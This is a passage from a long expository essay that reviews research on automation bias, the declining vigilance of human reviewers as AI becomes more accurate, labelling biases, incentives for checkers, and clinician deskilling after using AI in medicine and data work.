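A hospital might hope to prevent this by teaching physicians how AI systems fail. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

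Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see the original recommendations. For the other half, they deliberately added errors to three of the six. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which version each participant had seen, based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

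Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) in the preprint. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, at about 23 points if the errors did not lower scores on the other cases.

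Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Physicians with 20 hours of training were still vulnerable to being swayed by the AI, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a behavioural nudge on another 72 physicians.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors did worse than colleagues who had good advice, but they may not have done worse than they would have alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, gives some idea of how much good advice helps. It gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies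 on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%.

If good advice did as little for the physicians in Pakistan, the planted errors caused nearly all of the gap between the two groups. But Goh's physicians had to ask GPT-4 their own questions, while Qazi's could open a finished recommendation. A finished recommendation is easier to adopt, so it probably sways physicians more, whether it is right or wrong.

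### When clinicians disregard correct advice

In Goh's trial, GPT-4 scored 92% working alone, 16 percentage points more than the physicians who could consult it. Some physicians may have asked it the wrong questions, and others may have read a good answer and not believed it.

A study of heart ultrasound scans is less open to doubt because the software produced its results without being prompted. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists were asked to read 200 scans. Half of the patients had severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The software flagged all 100 of these patients, 18 of the 50 with moderate narrowing, and none of the 50 with mild or no narrowing.

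The cardiologists detected 79.4% of the severe cases without the software and 83.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting every flag would have caught every severe case and produced 18 false alarms, but they still missed about one in six. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, which is where the software's flag would have been most useful. The software did make them about 24% faster. Echo IQ, whose product the study tested, is one of the listed affiliations, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how often cardiologists ignored its software.

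In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the resulting diagnoses were correct. In the other 104 they rejected the AI's answer, and only 33 of their final diagnoses were correct, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of the remaining 71.

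Overall, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. The AI had disagreed with the clinician in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had also given. A study that compared only the answers before and after the AI's advice would count these 33 errors as harm from following it.

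Overreliance and underreliance can also occur in the same group. The surgeons who accepted 61% of incorrect overlays rejected 23% of correct ones. Telling them to be more sceptical might lead them to accept fewer incorrect overlays but reject more correct ones.

### Why the results differ

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. When the suggested rating was wrong, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But even they got most of those mammograms wrong, and Taib's readers, who had years of practice, missed most of the cancers that the software had missed. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported Dratsch's findings as a warning for radiologists at every level of expertise.

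Experienced clinicians also seem to resist correct advice more. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. Playford and colleagues had the impression that their more experienced cardiologists were less willing to use the software, but with five readers the pattern was not statistically significant. Professors and senior residents in the ear study were better than junior residents at judging when to reject advice. The final diagnosis was correct after 11 of 26 rejections by professors and 14 of 30 by senior residents, but only 8 of 48 by junior residents. Experience therefore seems to make clinicians less likely to accept advice in general, and only somewhat better at judging when they should.

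The type of error also matters, because some errors are much easier to check than others. A reader can dismiss a false mark on a mammogram after examining the marked area, but has to search the whole image to find a tumour the software missed. This fits Taib's finding that readers handled false alarms better with the software but missed more cancers. It also fits earlier research, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, in which automation bias increased with the complexity of checking. Checking was especially hard for Vinas's physicians, who had to keep track of treatments and recoveries across 60 patients.

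Although difficulty can make people rely more on an AI, clinicians in Choudhury's study trusted its recommendations less on cases they considered hard to diagnose. People may become wary when they know a case is difficult, and defer more readily when a wrong answer looks plausible and they don't realise it needs checking.

Researchers also plant far more errors than most working systems make. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, Choudhury's in 52%, and Taib's software erred on 47% of the chosen mammograms. The surgeons' acceptance rates imply that about 31% of their overlays were wrong. Someone used to a reliable system has good reason to follow it and may miss a sudden run of errors. But frequent errors also give reviewers more chances to become suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The experiments can't show which effect is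 stronger, because they did not vary the error rate alone.

Laboratory conditions could also distort the results in either direction. A physician diagnosing a fictitious patient has less reason to double-check than one who must face the patient's family, but also has fewer interruptions. *Black Box Warning* cites a study from actual practice, of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. That acceptance rate is well below the surgeons' 61%, but clinicians can also readily check a heart tracing themselves.

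Even a strong bias may do limited harm if the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose mammography software misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If readers' detection of those 10 falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Taib's experiment, they miss about three more cancers. They still find more cancers overall if the software helps them detect more than three extra cancers among the other 90. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening, Sánchez reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. The gains evidently outweighed the losses, but the software may still have led radiologists to miss some tumours they would otherwise have found.

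## Rare errors and long queues in data processing

In the experiments on AI advice, people saw a wrong suggestion every two to four cases. A data worker who checks invoices may go through fifty or two hundred correct records before the next wrong one, and that number grows as the model becomes more accurate.

Suppose a company's model reads 5,000 records a day and people check all of them. If the model gets 2% wrong and the checkers catch 60% of the errors, 40 of the day's 100 errors get through. The company then switches to a model that gets only 0.5% wrong, or 25 records a day. Because the checkers now see so few errors, they catch only 30% of them, and an average of 17.5 a day get through. The new model makes a quarter as many errors, but the number that get through falls by only a little more than half. If the checkers had still caught 60%, only 10 would have got through.

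The better model is still worth having, because without any checkers it would let through 25 errors, fewer than the old model and its checkers did together. But the checkers used to remove 60 errors a day and now remove seven or eight. If they also introduce errors into 2 in every 1,000 correct records, they add about 10 errors a day, more than they remove.

The catch rates in this example are illustrative. There are good reasons to expect a catch rate to fall as errors become rarer, but there is much less evidence about how far it falls.

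### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists analyse this kind of work with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to distinguish two things from their readiness to report one of them. A checker who looks at an invoice total forms an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong totals look more suspicious on average, but a smudge may make a correct total look suspicious, and a wrong total may look ordinary. Sensitivity is how well these impressions separate wrong records from correct ones. The threshold is how suspicious a record must look before the checker calls it an error.

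Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alarms, in which the checker queries a correct record. (A false alarm becomes a wrongful override only if the checker goes on to change the record to something wrong.) To reduce both kinds of mistake, the checker needs higher sensitivity, which might come from training or from seeing the whole invoice. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

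d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the checkers who caught 60% of errors also queried 2% of the correct records, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. If their catch rate drops to 30% and d′ stays the same, they can still tell errors from correct records as well as before, but they need stronger evidence to query a record and so query only about 0.2% of the correct ones.

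Demanding more evidence before querying a record can be sensible when errors are rarer. At a 2% error rate there are 49 correct records for every wrong one, and at 0.5% there are 199, so a checker who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand about four times as much evidence at the lower rate. But a company may lose far more from one wrong payment than from a dozen needless queries, in which case it would want checkers to query records on weaker evidence than they would need if the aim were to minimise mistakes.

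### Labelling rare cells

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested ways for a labelling operation to reduce this effect. They ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants had to identify blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell, without help from AI.

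Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images labellers saw were "gold" items, for which the researchers already knew the answer. Labellers learned whether they were right on the gold items, and only those items counted towards the prizes. The researchers randomly divided the labellers into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the gold items in two groups and 50% in the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to give a probability.

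When 20% of the gold items were blasts, labellers missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When half of the gold items were blasts, labellers missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the images they had to label contained no more blasts than before. They seem to have learned how common blasts were from the gold items, which gave them feedback, and lowered their threshold for calling a cell a blast.

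Labelling companies often give each image to several people and take the majority answer. This works well if people make different mistakes, but the prevalence effect makes everyone more likely to answer "no". When people gave yes-or-no answers and 20% of the gold items were blasts, pooling nine answers per image still missed 28% of blasts.

Pooling can even make matters worse. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory study in which students missed an average of 51.1% of blasts when only 10% of the images showed one. If each labeller has a probability p of spotting a blast, the probability that a majority of three will spot it is:

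p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. The formula assumes that every labeller is equally good, but the students' data followed the same pattern, and the miss rate rose as the researchers pooled more answers.

One remedy was to balance the gold items. Another was to ask labellers for probabilities, because a plain "no" doesn't show that a labeller thought a cell was 40% likely to be a blast. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, pooled probabilities missed far fewer blasts than pooled yes-or-no answers.

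The lowest miss rate in those groups came from correcting the probabilities after pooling them. The researchers compared pooled answers on the gold items with the truth and fitted a curve:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here, p is the pooled probability, p′ is the corrected one, and α and β are the values that best fit the gold items. In one example, about three quarters of the images with a pooled probability between 29% and 43% were actually blasts. The correction moved many of these above 50%. It reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

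The researchers had already applied the same correction to each labeller's answers before pooling them. On its own, that step raised individual labellers' miss rate to nearly 60%, and pooling their answers left it at around 55%. Epping and colleagues note that individual corrections can be unstable when each person has seen only a modest number of gold items.

Labelling mistakes also carried over into the AI systems trained on them. Image-recognition networks trained on the pooled yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, only slightly fewer than the labels did. Blasts, at one in five, were also more common than errors usually are in an invoice queue, so these results may understate the problem there.

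### When the rare thing is an AI's mistake

A person who reviews AI output is looking for errors, which become rarer as the AI becomes more accurate. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested this with a search for a perfect letter T among similar shapes. A mock AI drew a box around the shape it identified as the T, and the researchers set its accuracy between 50% and 95%.

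People were more accurate overall when the AI was more accurate. But when the AI boxed a wrong shape in an image with no T, people who used the 95% accurate AI noticed the mistake significantly less often than people who used the 50% accurate one, even though checking only required looking inside the box. When the AI failed to mark a T, people found it less than 70% of the time at every level of AI accuracy, while people working without AI found about 74% of the Ts.

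The decline in noticing false boxes is weak evidence, because each person with the 95% accurate AI saw only two. In a follow-up with 587 people and an AI that was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, people again tended to notice fewer errors as accuracy rose, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither experiment shows what would happen in a queue with one error in every 200 records.

### Hours in the queue

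People can miss a rare error even in their first minute of work, and their attention also fades with time, as Bainbridge noted of plant operators. Having to handle each record may help data workers stay attentive, although keeping a log did little for Bainbridge's operators. A tired checker may become less able to tell wrong records from correct ones, as well as needing stronger evidence before querying a record. Asking the checker to query more records would not restore the lost ability.

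The length of the queue also limits how carefully reviewers can check each record. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), proper review requires that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs not exceed the reviewers' available time. At 20 seconds each, 5,000 records take almost 28 hours, or a seven-hour day for four people. If the volume doubles and the company hires nobody, each record gets 10 seconds.

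Naito offers this as an untested hypothesis about institutions, but cites supporting evidence from patent offices. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average. Hiring may not keep up for long either. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity offsets about 2.6 years of growth.

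A company may not notice that its checking has deteriorated, because it mostly hears about the errors that people catch. In the example queue, the new model cuts errors to a quarter of their former number, and nearly half as many get through as before. But corrections fall from 60 a day to 7.5, so a manager who counted corrections would conclude that errors had fallen to an eighth of their former level.

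### The price of vigilance

Checkers also need a reason to make the effort. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate, which they called the human–AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

In Yin's version, the employer can't see how hard people check and pays them according to whether the finished records are correct. Pay can't fall below zero. A worker can submit the AI's output unchanged without any effort. Checking takes effort and catches some of the AI's errors, but never makes a correct record wrong. The worker knows how often the AI is wrong and cares only about pay and effort.

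Suppose checking a record costs the worker effort worth one cent and catches 60% of errors. If the company pays a bonus R for each correct record and the AI's error rate is p, checking raises the expected bonus by 0.6 × p × R, because it makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. The worker will check only if this increase is at least one cent, so R must be about 83 cents at a 2% error rate and $3.33 at 0.5%. For 5,000 records a day, the effort of checking is worth $50, but the company would pay about $4,100 in bonuses at the 2% error rate and $16,600 at 0.5%, nearly all of it for records that the AI got right by itself.

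Yin and colleagues proved that pay of this kind, in which every correct record adds a fixed amount, must grow at least in proportion to 1/p if the worker is neutral about risk. Under more complicated rules, such as a bonus for a perfect day, pay must still grow without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but the minimum they proved grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower.

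Deducting $3.33 from the day's wages for every error that gets through would create the same incentive for much less money, but only if the company knew the right answer for every record. If it could check only 1% of them, it would have to deduct $333 per error it found, which is more than many workers earn in a day. Yin's solution is to pay a bonus for catching seeded errors, because the employer decides how common those are.

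According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company facing this problem may rationally delay a better AI, let the AI work alone and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It would do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. The article also claims that professional norms alone won't sustain attention, but its model can't establish this because it assumes that workers care only about pay and effort.

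Experiments support the idea that people adjust their effort to the AI. In an online fact-checking experiment described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses designed to encourage checking improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the bonuses also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks, which would be a serious problem in a long queue.

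Reducing effort is sometimes the right choice. In Qi and Wang's model, from *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), workers who judge a better AI correctly spend less time on each task, complete more tasks and achieve more overall. But workers who overrate the AI can cut their effort so much that a better AI lowers total performance. Matzen's results fit this explanation. Among people who used the AI that was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy correctly answered 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly.

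### Work that passes the automatic checks

Data companies can run automatic checks before a person sees a record, such as confirming that a date field contains a date. A valid date from the wrong invoice would pass this check. AI agents, which carry out a whole task and return finished work, can make similar errors that are much harder to find.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each solution had to pass automatic checks, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. For each person, the agent did two tasks correctly, visibly failed the checks on two, and left a silent defect in the other two, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements.

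In one task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error. A person could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

People fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, people rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The rarity of errors doesn't explain these failures well, because the agent's work was faulty in four of every six tasks.

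Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. More experienced programmers did better, but people who often used AI agents did not.

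A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the lower figure comes from only six people and some defects were much harder to find than others. If scrutiny fades this quickly, catching one error would hardly help a data worker catch the next, which is on average 200 records away at a 0.5% error rate.

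### Checking data extracted from research papers

Researchers who combine the results of published studies have to copy figures and descriptions out of many papers. Macnamara's 2026 commentary, *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a test by Jansen and colleagues of eight language models. Together the models took less than an hour to do extraction work that would take a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they extracted.

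Other studies also show wide variation. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports errors in 5.2% of the extracted data. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, average accuracy was 73%, and about a quarter of the extracted costs were incorrect. The studies used different papers and questions, so the gap can't establish that one system is better, but it does show that an overall error rate can hide fields where errors are common. A checker who has just confirmed a long run of correct publication dates may not be ready for those errors.

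Many of the errors are omissions. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* classified 164 errors by OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model. In 83 of them the model had left out information that was in the source, and in 14 it had invented data. Newer models still omit information. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, a study of orthopaedic research, most of the faulty answers were partly correct but lacked a minor detail, such as the range of a measurement. Some errors were more serious, such as assigning a surgical technique to a patient's first operation when it belonged to a later one.

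Omissions, like tumours that software leaves unmarked, are harder to check than wrong entries. A checker may have to read the whole paper to find one, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Macnamara notes that a careful researcher would also look at supplements, data repositories and earlier versions of the study, while an AI working from a single PDF can give the false impression that it has considered everything. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* concedes that a full second review would cancel out the time saved, and recommends checking a sample of the riskiest items instead.

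These error rates describe the AI's output before anyone corrects it, so they don't show how many errors a checker would catch. Macnamara says researchers still need to test whether AI makes people biased or complacent when they extract data, and proposes randomly assigning skilled researchers to work without AI or with AI as an assistant, a second coder or a judge.

### Labels that a model has already proposed

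Labelling teams often show people a model's proposed label and ask them to confirm or correct it. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 pieces of text. They agreed with each other and with the model 70–80% of the time. When they labelled text without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels.

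That comparison is weak evidence about accuracy. Two people shown the same wrong label may agree because they both accepted it. With only two labellers and 40 texts, a slight fall in agreement could also be due to chance. If a company later uses such labels to evaluate the model, any errors people accepted will count as correct answers and make the model look more accurate than it is.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing crowdworkers a language model's suggestions shifted their labels towards those suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. Specialists might resist such suggestions more confidently, but the study did not include any.

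*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts in several languages reveal about their writers, showed annotators the model's answer only after they had recorded their own. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. Some were human omissions. For example, one Italian writer commented that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and the model correctly inferred that the writer was vegetarian, but the annotators had overlooked the comment. Labelling first preserves an independent judgement to compare with the model's, but it takes longer. If it added 50% to the time spent on the 5,000-record queue, the company would need six checkers instead of four.

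## What working with AI does to skill and later judgement

Seeing an AI's answer can sway a reviewer's judgement of that case. After months of such work, reviewers may also judge differently when they work without the AI. They may have learned to repeat its mistakes, or lost some of the skill they need to notice them. New staff may never acquire that skill.

Any of these changes would lower the catch rate. The insurance reviewer, for example, corrects half of a model's wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct ones. If the model is wrong on 8% of claims, review lowers the error rate to about 6.8%. If years of confirming recommendations then reduce the catch rate to 30%, and the rate of wrongful overrides stays the same, the error rate rises to about 8.4%, which is worse than the model alone. The model and the procedure haven't changed, so the insurer has no obvious reason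 to look for a problem.

### Repeating the AI's mistakes without the AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after it stops advising them. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half if most were light. A simulated AI labelled each picture "positive" or "negative". Its label was always wrong for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for all others.

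In one experiment, 199 people recruited online classified 60 samples, and about half of the participants were shown an AI's labels. Everyone then classified another 25 samples without labels. While the AI group could see the labels, they misclassified 35% of the samples that the AI always got wrong. Without the labels, they still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for people who had never seen the labels. They made almost no errors on the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, so a general test of their accuracy would have missed most of the damage, which affected exactly the cases where the AI's labels needed review.

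Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have needed time to return to looking carefully. Five of the unlabelled samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not. Carelessness alone would not push answers in one direction, so at least some people had probably learned a rule.

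In another experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples while using it and 33% afterwards without it. Those who started without it misclassified 7%, but this rose to 37% when the AI began to advise them. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, but noticing did not protect them from misclassifying samples.

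Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but participants did the unaided round in the same session as the aided one. They were not clinicians, and after a short practice round nobody told them which answers were right. Seeing biopsy results later gives a radiologist a chance to unlearn a bad rule, but an insurance reviewer who never hears what happened to a denied claim has no such chance.

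### Warning people beforehand

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the same researchers tried to prevent this with a message at the start of the task. The participants were again non-experts, with 175 students in the first experiment and 198 and 243 online participants in the other two. Some of the students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the later experiments, the message warned that AI systems in general can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate averages of two subgroups.

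| Experiment | Group | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups made fewer errors in every comparison, but not all of the differences were statistically significant. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. The second experiment gives the clearest evidence, because warned people made significantly fewer errors across the whole task. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once it was off, the warned group had an error rate of 15% and the unwarned group 24%, but this difference was not significant.

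Vicente and Matute still conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced adopted bias, because with the AI off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had its help. But this doesn't establish that the warning worked, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. None of the three experiments found that a warning changed how people classified the evenly split samples. A warning is easy to give and may help, but a hospital should not count on it to keep its reviewers' judgement independent.

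People's knowledge of the AI's reliability also seemed to matter less than their caution. In the first experiment, the students who had read neither figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true figure of 17% than those of the other two groups, yet they copied the AI's errors the most.

There is less evidence from practising clinicians. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians gradually changed how they made decisions after seeing many predictions from a model of a kidney condition in children. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. If the criteria were good, the clinicians may have become better at the task, but they would still have become less useful as an independent check, because they would now tend to make the same errors as the model.

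### When people's answers train the AI

A labelling company may train a model on its workers' labels and then show the model's suggestions to the same workers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how a small bias can grow in this kind of arrangement.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

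The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and only 63% were correct. When a network can't predict an answer from the picture, it makes the fewest mistakes by guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two artificial sets of labels, both of which contained 53% "more sad" answers. The network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were random. For a labelling company, the risk of this effect is therefore greatest on ambiguous items, where workers often disagree.

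A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. For each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. When people saw other people's answers instead, their initial answers did not become significantly more biased.

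Both the network's stronger bias and its label as an AI contributed. People who thought the network was another person reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who thought human answers came from an AI reached 54.6%.

These people always answered before seeing the network's answer, and their answers still drifted towards its bias. When reviewers record their own judgement first, the AI's suggestion on that case can't affect it, but its suggestions on earlier cases still can. An organisation that uses these first answers to measure independent judgement could mistake growing agreement with the AI for growing accuracy.

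Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the new, more biased answers, so the experiment covered only one cycle of the feedback loop. It also used faces that people saw for only half a second. Careful labellers with clear images would give a network less inconsistency to amplify.

### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

People can also lose a skill without adopting a bias. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, defines deskilling by AI as the decline of clinicians' existing skills because they practise less independently. This definition excludes trainees who never had the skill, and their case needs different evidence.

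The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months afterwards. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

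Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or cancer in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with and without AI, nearly twice as many as in the first. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also stresses that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting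 the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

The results on days when the AI was on add to the doubt. With its help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI helped at all, something must have lowered detection on those days too. The doctors may have become less careful whether or not the AI was on, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy hardly changed.

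If the decline was real, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose their ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. That would be a change of habit, which a doctor could presumably reverse faster than a loss of ability. This explanation fits an earlier eye-tracking study they cite, in which Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them look for polyps.

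A real decline would also affect how researchers should interpret trials of AI. Within the second period alone, the AI seems to have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but detection with AI was no higher than the doctors' original rate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that other trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI in the same way if the doctors in the comparison group already use it on other patients.

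Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They do not consider this harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. But the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and researchers still need to find out whether the effect is real. Sánchez also considers the finding a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

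### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they do not require a laboratory result.

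The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds of finding one were about the same afterwards as before (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). If the two measures are comparable, this result is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A decline might therefore appear while people use AI and fade after they stop. If so, it would persist among reviewers at a hospital that keeps using AI.

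Another, simpler explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors may have paid the AI little attention, since it did not help them find more polyps even while it was on. People who ignore a system are unlikely to lose much skill from using it.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after they began using AI on other patients. Those who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not change significantly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill from using it.

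### Trainees who may never learn

Researchers can compare an experienced doctor's results with that doctor's earlier results. A trainee has no earlier skill to lose, so researchers have to ask how good the trainee would have become without AI.

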